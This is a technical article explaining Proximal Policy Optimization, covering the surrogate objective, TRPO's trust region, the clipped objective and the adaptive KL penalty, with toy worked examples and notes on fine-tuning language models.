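# Proximal Policy Optimization: the clipped objective, the adaptive KL penalty, and their use in training language models

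## Why must a policy update be limited?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers have since used PPO and methods derived from it to fine-tune large language models. PPO takes several learning steps on each batch of experience and is designed to keep the system's behaviour after those steps close to the behaviour that produced the batch. One variant does this by clipping a ratio of probabilities, and the other by subtracting a penalty whose size adapts during training. Both address a problem that predates PPO and arises from how reinforcement learning gets its data.

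### States, actions and advantages

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting as an agent that acts on an environment and gets observations back. At each step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R_t$. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a probability distribution over actions in each state. For a walking robot, the state is the position and velocity of its joints, and the action is a set of torques. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself, which outputs a probability for every possible next token.

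The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, $J(\pi)$. Most of the theory discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

Reward alone is a poor guide to whether an action was good, because some states are favourable whatever the agent does. The value $V(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows its policy, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as how much better it is, on average, to take that action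 than to sample one from the policy. The advantage averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy. An algorithm never has the true advantage, so it uses an estimate $A_t$ for the action it sampled, usually computed with the help of a value model (or critic), a network that learns to predict $V$.

Policy gradient methods turn these estimates into a direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$. The usual estimator is

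$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $N$ is the number of sampled actions in the batch. The gradient of the log-probability points toward parameters that make the sampled action more likely. Multiplying by the advantage keeps that direction for an action that did better than expected and reverses it for an action that did worse. So the method raises the probability of the good surprises and lowers that of the bad ones. The formula gives a direction and leaves open how far to go.

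### Old data, new policy

After one such step the policy has changed, and the batch no longer reflects how the current policy would behave. Collecting a fresh batch for every step solves this but requires a lot of data. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015), a simulated one-legged hopper needed 200 updates, each using a million time steps of simulation. Taking several steps on each batch would get more use from the data, but when Schulman and colleagues tried this in 2017 with the plain policy gradient objective, they found that it "often leads to destructively large policy updates".

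A step that is too large does more damage in reinforcement learning than in ordinary supervised learning. An image classifier can recover from a bad step because its training images stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, so a bad step can also make the next batch of data worse. For example, a robot that has just learned to fall over collects its next batch while lying on the floor. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that a wrong step size can therefore degrade the policy severely.

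### The surrogate objective

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much old data can reveal about a new policy. Call the policy that collected the batch the old policy. There is an exact identity for the performance of any new one:

$$J(\text{new}) = J(\text{old}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

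The new policy's gain over the old one equals the sum of the old policy's advantages along the path that the new policy takes. But the states and actions in that sum come from the new policy, which has not been run yet. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the dependence on the new policy's states as the reason this equation is intractable to optimise directly.

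The actions are easy to correct for. Define the probability ratio

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which equals 1 before any update. If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the old one did, counting that sample double gives the right average. The states are harder. An exact correction would multiply together the ratios of all the earlier actions, and that product varies too wildly over long sequences to be much use. Kakade and Langford's approach was to keep the states of the old policy and consider only the change in actions. Written with the ratio, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r_t A_t$ over the batch. This is the surrogate objective; adding $J(\text{old})$ and the discounted sum over time turns it into an estimate, $L$, of the new policy's performance.

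A toy task shows how good the estimate is. An agent has two chances to press a button and earns a reward of 1 for pressing exactly once. Its policy has a single parameter $p$, the probability of pressing at either chance, and rewards are not discounted. The policy's true performance is $2p(1-p)$. If the old policy has $p = 0.25$, the surrogate estimate is $p + 0.125$.

| New value of p | Surrogate estimate | True performance |
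|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (old policy) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.35 | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| 0.45 | 0.575 | 0.495 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 1.125 | 0 |

At the old policy, the two columns have the same value and slope. The error grows with the square of the step, from 0.02 when $p$ moves by 0.1 to 0.08 when it moves by 0.2. An optimiser that maximised the surrogate would push $p$ to 1, where the estimate exceeds the task's maximum reward and the true performance is zero. The surrogate is wrong there because it ignores how the new policy changes the states the agent reaches. Under the old policy, the agent usually reached its second chance without having pressed, so pressing had a positive advantage on average. With $p = 1$, the agent has always pressed already by then.

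*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) describes the surrogate's gradient as "only predictive of the policy gradient locally". The surrogate matches the true objective to first order around the old policy, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. Kakade and Langford proved this for updates in which the new policy follows some improved policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. The change in performance is a term proportional to $\alpha$, which the surrogate captures, plus an error of order $\alpha^2$. The first term outweighs the error when $\alpha$ is small, but at $\alpha = 1$ performance can drop a long way.

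The unlimited surrogate does about as badly on simulated robot tasks as the toy example suggests. Schulman and colleagues tested it in 2017 on seven such tasks, with three runs of each, and scaled the scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result of any method in the comparison. The average score was −0.39. It was negative because of one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah", on which training left the robot performing worse than a random policy. The average therefore reflects the worst case more than the typical run.

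For language models the approximation takes a slightly different form, because a whole response usually receives a single reward. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. The exact correction for a response is the product of these ratios. The token-by-token surrogate keeps only $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$ and drops every term that multiplies two or more deviations. In an extreme case where every ratio is 1.01, the product over 100 tokens is about 2.7 and the approximation is 2. Over 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. Real deviations have mixed signs and partly cancel, but the ratios in a long response still have to stay closer to 1 for the approximation to hold.

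### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To limit a step one needs a measure of its size, and distance between parameters is a poor one, since a small change in a network's weights can alter its behaviour a lot or hardly at all. The theory compares the two policies' action probabilities instead. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{old}, \text{new}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\right|,$$

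which is the amount of probability that has moved from some actions to others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}, \text{new}) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)},$$

the average, over the old policy's actions, of how much less likely the new policy makes them on a logarithmic scale.

In the button task, a move from $p = 0.25$ to $p = 0.35$ shifts a tenth of the probability, so the total variation is 0.1. KL(old, new) is 0.0232 and KL(new, old) is 0.0247, so the order of the arguments hardly matters for a step this small. It matters a great deal for the jump to $p = 1$, where KL(new, old) is 1.39 but KL(old, new) is infinite, because the new policy never takes an action that the old one took three times out of four.

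Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, guarantees that little probability has moved when the KL divergence is small. For the small step, the bound is 0.108 and the true total variation is 0.1. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the inequality is loose when the change falls on only a few tokens.

### A guarantee, and its price

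Kakade and Langford's result covered only mixtures of two policies, an awkward form for neural networks. Schulman and colleagues extended it in 2015 to any pair of policies. Let $\alpha$ be the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state. The two policies can be run side by side with shared random numbers so that, in any given state, they pick the same action with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. While they have agreed at every step, they are in the same state and the surrogate is exact. Errors arise only when the policies have disagreed before and disagree again, which contributes two factors of $\alpha$. Summed over all discounted time steps, the error is at most $4\gamma \max|A|\,\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$.

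Replacing $\alpha^2$ by the KL divergence, which is never smaller, produces the policy improvement bound:

$$J(\text{new}) \ge L(\text{new}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}(\text{old}, \text{new}), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

When the new policy equals the old one, the two sides are equal. Any policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise true performance, so an algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every round never makes the policy worse, provided that its advantage values are exact. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Pinsker's inequality holds for either direction of the divergence, so KL(new, old) gives the same guarantee.

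The price is in $C$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, it comes to $4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 39{,}600$. A KL divergence of 0.01, which is modest, would incur a penalty of 396, whereas the discounted advantages over an entire run cannot add up to more than 100. One can also ask how large a step could possibly pay for itself. The expected advantage of the new policy in a state is at most twice the total variation, so the total gain is at most 200 times the total variation. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this means that the bound can certify an improvement only if the policy changes fewer than about one action in 400, with a KL divergence below roughly 0.000013. That is the most favourable case imaginable, with the best possible advantages in every state. Typical steps would have to be smaller still, and each of them would need new data. (Schulman and colleagues used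 a slightly weaker inequality than Pinsker's in the derivation. The sharper one would halve $C$ and rescue nothing.)

The problem is worse for language models, which usually train without a discount because whether an answer is correct often becomes clear only at its last token. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $C$ grows without limit. Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, prove that at $\gamma = 1$ the region certified by the classical theory contains only the old policy. A version of the bound for responses of fixed length avoids the division by zero but is hardly more useful. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, *Trust Region Masking* puts the possible error at 1,677, on a task where the reward is at most 1. The tighter bounds in the same paper reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2, still several times the maximum reward. The theory therefore gives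 a good reason to limit the change in the policy and a sensible way to measure it, but no usable limit.

### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman and colleagues' response in 2015 was to keep the form of the bound and give up its constant. A smaller penalty coefficient would allow larger steps, but they found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. Their algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), has a hard constraint instead:

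$$\text{maximise } \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[r_t A_t] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t[\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}, \text{new})] \le \delta.$$

The symbol $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the batch. The policies that satisfy the constraint form the trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy in which the surrogate should be reliable. In the robot experiments $\delta$ was 0.01, nearly 800 times the largest value that the bound above could justify. TRPO also constrains the average divergence over visited states rather than the maximum that the theory requires, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. On a small pole-balancing task, where constraining the maximum was feasible, that version learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that an update under the average constraint can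 reduce performance by no more than an amount that depends on $\delta$.

Each TRPO update has three stages. The first finds a step direction by approximating the surrogate with a linear function and the KL divergence with a quadratic, whose coefficients form the Fisher information matrix $F$. The best direction $x$ under this approximation solves $Fx = g$, where $g$ is the surrogate's gradient. Even for an Atari policy with only 33,500 parameters, $F$ would have more than a billion entries, so TRPO never builds it. Instead, the conjugate gradient algorithm finds an approximate solution from products of $F$ with single vectors, and about ten such products were enough. The second stage scales the step so that the quadratic approximation of the divergence equals $\delta$. The third is a line search, which shrinks the step until the surrogate improves and the actual divergence is within $\delta$.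 Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

TRPO worked well for its time, training simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. The closest alternative, the natural policy gradient, uses the same matrix but with a fixed penalty coefficient. Even with its step size tuned on each task, it never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. The learning curves average only five runs per method, but this difference is large.

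Opinions differ on how demanding the procedure is. The 2015 paper estimates that a naive implementation would spend over 90% of its computation on the products with $F$. Using only a tenth of the data for these products reduces their computation to about that of the gradient. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* later called TRPO computationally demanding because of these products, and *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (2023) also cited the large number of fresh samples that each update needs. Wang and colleagues consider the second-order method hard to scale to complex networks.

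In 2017, Schulman and colleagues raised a more practical objection to TRPO. It is incompatible with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with sharing parameters between the policy and the value model. They do not explain why, but the problem with dropout is probably that two evaluations of the same policy give different probabilities, which makes it hard to measure how far the policy has moved. Sharing parameters probably causes trouble because each step must also reduce the value model's prediction error, and TRPO's constrained problem does not include that goal.

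PPO was designed to match "the data efficiency and reliable performance of TRPO" using only first-order optimisation, meaning ordinary gradient steps without the matrix $F$ or a line search. Experiments in the PPO paper indicated that gradient ascent with a fixed penalty coefficient was not enough, because the right coefficient differs between problems and changes during a single run. PPO therefore makes the surrogate objective itself discourage large policy changes, either by clipping the probability ratio or by adjusting the penalty coefficient after every update.

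## How does the clipped objective limit an update?

PPO-Clip is the more widely used of PPO's two variants. It replaces the surrogate objective, the batch average of $r_t A_t$, with

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\right].$$

The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ as it is and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$ in 2017, which makes the range 0.8 to 1.2. OpenAI's teaching documentation, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual values for $\epsilon$. *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that some users lower $\epsilon$ as training progresses. Schulman and colleagues also tried clipping the logarithm of the ratio and found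 that it worked no better.

The formula is easier to follow in a shorter form that Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, proves equivalent:

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ A_t + \epsilon |A_t|\big).$$

The clipped ratio times $A_t$ lies between $A_t - \epsilon|A_t|$ and $A_t + \epsilon|A_t|$. The objective takes the smaller of this product and the unclipped $r_t A_t$, which removes the lower bound but keeps the upper one. Each sample contributes $A_t$ at the start of the update, when its ratio is 1. Its contribution can then rise by at most $\epsilon|A_t|$, but the formula sets no limit on how far it can fall.

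### The four cases outside the range

When the ratio is inside the range, the clipped and unclipped terms are equal and clipping has no effect. Outside the range, the result depends on the sign of the advantage. With $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Contribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | live |
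| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | live |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

With a clip range of 0.2, a good action with an advantage of 1 contributes 1.2 to the objective once it has become 30% more likely. It would contribute the same amount at a ratio of 1.5 or 3, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a bad action that has become 30% less likely. When a good action has become less likely or a bad one more likely, the contribution still varies with the ratio, and the gradient pushes the policy to reverse the change.

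The gradient of the whole objective is therefore the surrogate's gradient with some samples left out. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[m_t\, r_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where the mask $m_t$ is 0 if $A_t > 0$ and $r_t > 1+\epsilon$, or if $A_t < 0$ and $r_t < 1-\epsilon$, and is 1 otherwise. Compared with the plain policy gradient, this has two extra factors, the ratio $r_t$ and the mask. Clipping acts only through the mask. It drops samples from the average and leaves the gradients of the others unchanged. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) relies on this fact to handle the kinks that clipping puts in the objective, because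 the clipped and unclipped gradients can differ only on samples at or beyond the edge of the range.

There is also a less obvious way to read the objective. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) shows that maximising it is the same as minimising a hinge loss, which for each sample is

$$|A_t| \max\big(0,\ \epsilon - \operatorname{sign}(A_t)(r_t - 1)\big).$$

Hinge losses come from classification, where an example stops contributing to the loss once it is on the correct side of a boundary by a set margin. In the clipped objective, the boundary is a ratio of 1, the margin is $\epsilon$, and the correct side is above 1 for good actions and below 1 for bad ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the loss reaches zero when every good action has a ratio of at least 1.2 and every bad action has a ratio of at most 0.8. Each sample, taken alone, therefore has its lowest loss at the corresponding limit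 or anywhere beyond it.

### What the minimum adds

A simpler objective would omit the minimum and average $\operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t$. Its gradient would be zero for every sample whose ratio is outside the clipping range, including samples that had moved in the wrong direction. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, a good action whose ratio had fallen to 0.7 would contribute a constant $0.8\,A_t$, and so no gradient to raise its probability again. Such samples are likely because one network sets the probabilities in every state, so a step that suits most of the batch can move the rest the wrong way.

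Wang and colleagues tested this simpler objective on simulated robots, and it failed on every task. They also found that taking the minimum made it much less common for samples to be outside the clipping range and worse off than at the start of the update.

The table compares the three objectives' estimates of performance on the button task from the previous section, in which pressing exactly once in two chances earns a reward of 1. The estimates use $\epsilon = 0.2$ and are averaged over everything the old policy might do.

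| New value of p | Unclipped surrogate | Clipped, without the minimum | PPO-Clip | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (old policy) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.30 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.420 |
| 0.40 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.450 | 0.344 | 0.375 |
| 1.00 | 1.125 | 0.450 | 0.281 | 0 |

PPO-Clip's estimate peaks at $p = 0.4$, where true performance is 0.48, close to the best possible 0.5. The unclipped surrogate keeps rising to $p = 1$. Without the minimum, the clipped estimate would be flat from 0.4 onward, so if a step overshot to 0.75, no gradient would bring the policy back. With the minimum, PPO-Clip has a gradient at 0.75, which comes from the cases in which the agent has already pressed once. A second press then has a negative advantage and has become much more likely, so the mask keeps those samples, and they pull $p$ back toward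 0.4.

Theorists have studied the minimum less. In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) prove that PPO converges under certain assumptions, but they simplify the mask to ignore the sign of the advantage. This gives the gradient of the objective without the minimum, the version that failed for Wang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the proof requires sufficiently small steps, but a proof that omits the minimum cannot explain why it matters so much in practice.

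### A bound on the surrogate, not on reward

Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a "pessimistic bound" on the unclipped one. In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) make this explicit by writing each sample's contribution as $r_t A_t - \Phi_t$. The penalty $\Phi_t$ is zero unless the mask drops the sample. For a dropped sample, it is $|A_t|$ times the distance between the ratio and the edge of the clipping range. If the upper edge is 1.2, an action with an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3 incurs a penalty of 0.1, which lowers its contribution from 1.3 to 1.2. Since the penalty is never negative, the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped objective.

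The clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, but not necessarily on the reward that the new policy will earn, although the introduction of the 2017 paper describes it as a lower bound on the policy's performance. The surrogate can overestimate performance, which is why the theory behind TRPO subtracts a penalty for the divergence between the policies. Wang and Yang (2026), in *ExO-PPO*, point out that PPO clips the ratio and ignores this penalty.

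The button task shows that the clipped estimate can exceed true performance. At $p = 0.3$ no ratio is outside the range, so the clipped and unclipped estimates are both 0.425, but true performance is only 0.420. At $p = 1$ the clipped estimate is 0.281 and true performance is zero. At $p = 0.4$, however, the clipped estimate is too low. So PPO-Clip lacks the guarantee of improvement that TRPO's theory offers, even with exact advantages and perfect optimisation.

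### How far exact maximisation moves the policy

The simplest case has one state and two actions, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy. One action has advantage $A$ and the other $-A$. If the new policy takes the better action with probability $x$, the two ratios are $2x$ and $2(1-x)$, and the clipped objective for $x \ge 0.5$ is

$$\tfrac{A}{2}\left[\min(2x,\ 1.2) - \max(2-2x,\ 0.8)\right].$$

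The objective rises from 0 at $x = 0.5$ to $0.2A$ at $x = 0.6$, where both ratios reach the edge of the clipping range, and is flat after that. Moving to the nearest maximum therefore changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The size of the advantage only scales the objective and does not move the maximum, so an action that is better by 0.001 gets the same increase in probability as one that is better by 1,000.

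KL(old, new) for this move is 0.0204. Colletti and Holzinger use the approximation $\epsilon^2/2$, which gives 0.02, to choose a target divergence comparable to a clipping range. Schulman and colleagues evaluated the clipped objective on a simulated one-legged hopper task, along the line from the old parameters to those after the first PPO update. It peaked at the updated policy, where the KL divergence was also about 0.02. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because a real batch contains many states whose ratios move by different amounts.

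The total variation in the two-action example is 0.1. The average of $|r - 1|$ over the old policy's actions is always twice the total variation, so a policy that kept every action's ratio within 0.2 of 1 could move at most a tenth of the probability in any state. That is about 40 times the largest change that TRPO's theoretical bound could guarantee to be an improvement with a discount factor of 0.99. The usual value of $\epsilon$ is therefore justified by experiments rather than by the bound.

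The objective has the same value for every $x$ from 0.6 to 1, so the answer of 0.6 depends on starting at 0.5 and stopping at the first maximum. As Liu observes, any ratio of $1+\epsilon$ or more is optimal for a single sample with a positive advantage. Noise in the advantage estimates can remove this tie. If the estimate for one action is +2 half the time and −1 the other half, the action's average contribution rises by 0.5 per unit of ratio up to a ratio of 1.2. Beyond 1.2, the mask drops the positive samples but keeps the negative ones, so the contribution falls at the same rate. The best ratio for that action, considered separately from the others, is therefore 1.2.

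Liu also finds that adding the same constant to the advantages of all actions in a state can change the maximum of the clipped objective, even though it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged when there is no clipping. Suppose an action has an old probability of 0.25 and an advantage of 3, and the only alternative has an advantage of −1. The nearest maximum is where the action's probability reaches 0.4 and the alternative's ratio has fallen to 0.8. Adding 1 to both advantages makes the alternative's advantage zero, so the alternative contributes nothing to the objective and the nearest maximum moves to 0.3. A value model that is wrong by a constant in some state can therefore change the size of the update that maximises the clipped objective there.

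### No barrier at the edge of the range

Clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving a sample's probability ratio further outside the clip range, but it does not prevent the ratio from moving further. OpenAI's documentation says that PPO-Clip "doesn't have a constraint at all", and Hsu and colleagues stress that clipping does not bound the size of any single step.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step on each batch, because the new policy still equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and the mask keeps every sample. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that this step is therefore identical to one on the unclipped surrogate. It is also an ordinary policy gradient step, because the gradient of a ratio equals the gradient of the log-probability when the ratio is 1. Döring and colleagues describe PPO's work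 on each batch as one ordinary step followed by increasingly biased ones. They prove that the bias grows at most in proportion to the distance the parameters have moved.

In Colletti and Holzinger's experiments, which use a standard configuration, PPO makes ten passes over 2,048 time steps in groups of 64, for a total of 320 gradient steps per batch. Clipping can act on any of these steps except the first, so an implementation that took only one step per batch would never clip.

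The size of the first step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Suppose the policy in the two-action example has one parameter, the log-odds of the better action, and is trained by plain gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1. If $A = 0.8$, the first step moves the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.60, almost exactly to the edge of the range. If $A = 4$, the same step moves it to 0.88, with a KL divergence of 0.43, about 21 times the value at the edge. Both samples' probability ratios are then outside the range on the side where the mask drops them, so their gradients are zero and the policy stays at 0.88 for the rest of the batch. The size of the advantage now determines how far the policy overshoots, although it made no difference to exact maximisation.

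Small steps do not guarantee that ratios stay in the range either, since gradients from samples that the mask keeps can also change the ratios of samples that it removes. This happens in the button task even at the exact maximum of the clipped objective. Pressing reaches a ratio of 1.2 at $p = 0.3$, but the ratio for not pressing is still 0.93. The samples in which not pressing was a mistake keep their gradients until that ratio falls to 0.8, at $p = 0.4$. Lowering the probability of not pressing raises the probability of pressing, whose ratio is by then 1.6. Large networks link actions and states in far more ways than this one parameter does, and Wang and colleagues measured ratios above 4 on their robot tasks.

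## How does the adaptive KL penalty limit an update?

PPO-Penalty, the other variant, leaves the probability ratio unclipped and charges the new policy for its distance from the old one. Its objective is

$$L^{\text{KLPEN}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[r_t A_t - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\text{old}, \text{new})\right].$$

The divergence covers every action available in state $s_t$, whereas clipping depends only on the probability ratio of the sampled action. Each unit of divergence lowers the objective by $\beta$, measured in units of advantage. TRPO's theory suggests an objective of this form, but with an impractically large coefficient. Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty performed worse than clipping and kept it as a baseline. They also mention that the penalty and clipping can be combined.

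### The adaptation rule

The user chooses a target divergence instead of a coefficient. After the last gradient step on a batch, the algorithm measures the average KL(old, new) over the batch. It halves $\beta$ if the result is below the target divided by 1.5, doubles $\beta$ if the result is above 1.5 times the target, and otherwise leaves it alone. With a target of 0.01, the thresholds are about 0.0067 and 0.015, and a run might begin like this:

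| Batch | β during the update | Measured KL(old, new) | β for the next batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.030 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.012 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.005 | 2 |

The first update in this example moved the policy three times as far as intended, and the rule does not undo it. The larger coefficient applies only to the next batch, which is collected with the policy that overshot. TRPO's line search would have shrunk the step before accepting it. Schulman and colleagues report that updates far from the target were rare and that $\beta$ adjusted quickly, so its initial value mattered little. The results were also not very sensitive to the constants 1.5 and 2.

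The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the adaptive KL penalty a relaxed version of the Lagrangian method. A Lagrange multiplier is the penalty coefficient at which the best solution to the penalised problem also solves the constrained one. PPO-Penalty makes one rough correction to its coefficient per batch, while the right value keeps changing.

Unlike a constraint, the rule also responds to steps that are too small. Any small step satisfies a constraint such as KL ≤ 0.01, but PPO-Penalty responds to a series of small steps by reducing $\beta$, which weakens the penalty on larger ones. Ten halvings in a row would reduce $\beta$ about a thousandfold, and the algorithm would then need ten doublings to restore it if the advantages became large again. The published rule has no lower limit on $\beta$ to prevent this.

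### Why a fixed coefficient is hard to choose

The earlier example of two equally likely actions with advantages $A$ and $-A$ shows what $\beta$ does. If $x$ is again the new probability of the better action, the penalised objective is

$$A(2x-1) + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log\big(4x(1-x)\big),$$

and it has a single maximum, where $(2x-1)/\big(x(1-x)\big) = 4A/\beta$.

| Advantages | β | New probability of the better action | KL(old, new) |
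|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| +1 and −1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.019 |
| +0.1 and −0.1 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.0002 |

Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ moved the better action to 0.60 whatever the size of the advantage. With the KL penalty, the step depends on $A/\beta$, so an action that is only slightly better gets only a slightly higher probability. This is sensible, but it means the right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the advantages. A KL divergence of 0.01 requires a $\beta$ of about 7 when the advantages are 1 and −1, and about 0.7 when they are a tenth of that size. Advantages differ in scale between tasks and change as a policy improves. Rescaling the advantages in each batch to a common spread removes the most obvious part of this variation.

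Schulman and colleagues' scores only weakly support the claim that a fixed coefficient is not enough. On the same seven robot tasks and scale as before, fixed coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. Adaptive penalties with targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. The best adaptive setting scored 0.02 higher than the best fixed one, with three runs per task. These tasks may be too similar to show much benefit from adaptation, since one coefficient suits them all fairly well.

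Suppose that in the two-action example the advantages stay at 1 and −1, each update starts from equal probabilities, and the optimiser finds the exact maximum. With a target of 0.01 and an initial $\beta$ of 1, the measured divergences are 0.24, 0.094, 0.029 and 0.0076, and $\beta$ settles at 8. If $\beta$ starts at 5, it alternates between 5 and 10 forever, with divergences of 0.019 and 0.0049. For small steps the divergence is roughly proportional to $1/\beta^2$, so doubling $\beta$ cuts it to about a quarter. But the upper threshold is only 2.25 times the lower one, so a single adjustment can move the divergence from above the acceptable range to below it. Real updates are noisier and stop short of the maximum, so the alternation is unlikely to be this regular.

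### What happens after an overshoot

The penalty has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because the old and new policies are still equal at that point and KL(old, new) is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. With $A = 4$ and a learning rate of 1, PPO-Penalty therefore overshoots to a probability of 0.88 on its first step, as PPO-Clip did.

Clipping left the probability at 0.88, but with a penalty coefficient of 5, the second step brings it back to 0.72. Further steps settle near 0.78, the maximum of the penalised objective. Hsu and colleagues describe this as a general advantage of the penalty, because a large step produces a large opposing gradient that moves the policy back before it collects new data.

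The gradient pulls the policy toward the maximum of the penalised objective, which can itself be too far from the old policy. At 0.78, the KL divergence is 0.18, which is 18 times a target of 0.01. The gradient can correct a step that overshoots this maximum within the same batch, but if the penalty coefficient is too small, only the adaptation rule can raise it, and this takes several batches.

### The direction of the divergence

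Schulman and colleagues (2017) penalise KL(old, new), the order that TRPO also uses, while theoretical work on PPO mostly penalises KL(new, old). KL(old, new) penalises abandoning actions that the old policy often took more than adopting actions that it rarely took, and KL(new, old) does the reverse. Suppose there are two actions and the new policy raises the probability of one of them from 1% to 50%. KL(old, new) is then 0.64 and KL(new, old) is 1.61. If the new policy instead cuts the probability from 50% to 1%, the two values swap.

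The direction of the KL divergence matters little for updates of the usual size. In the two-action example with advantages of 1 and −1, penalising KL(new, old) raises the better action's probability to 0.88 when $\beta = 1$, compared with 0.81 for KL(old, new), but both penalties raise it to 0.60 when $\beta = 5$. Hsu and colleagues show that the gradients of the two penalties differ by a term that depends on half the squared deviation of the ratio from 1. At a ratio of 1.2, the difference is about a tenth of the penalty's effect on the sample. They also found that the two divergences had a correlation close to 1 during training on common benchmark tasks, and that the two penalties performed similarly. KL(new, old) had a slight advantage in an artificial one-state problem where only one of many actions was the best.

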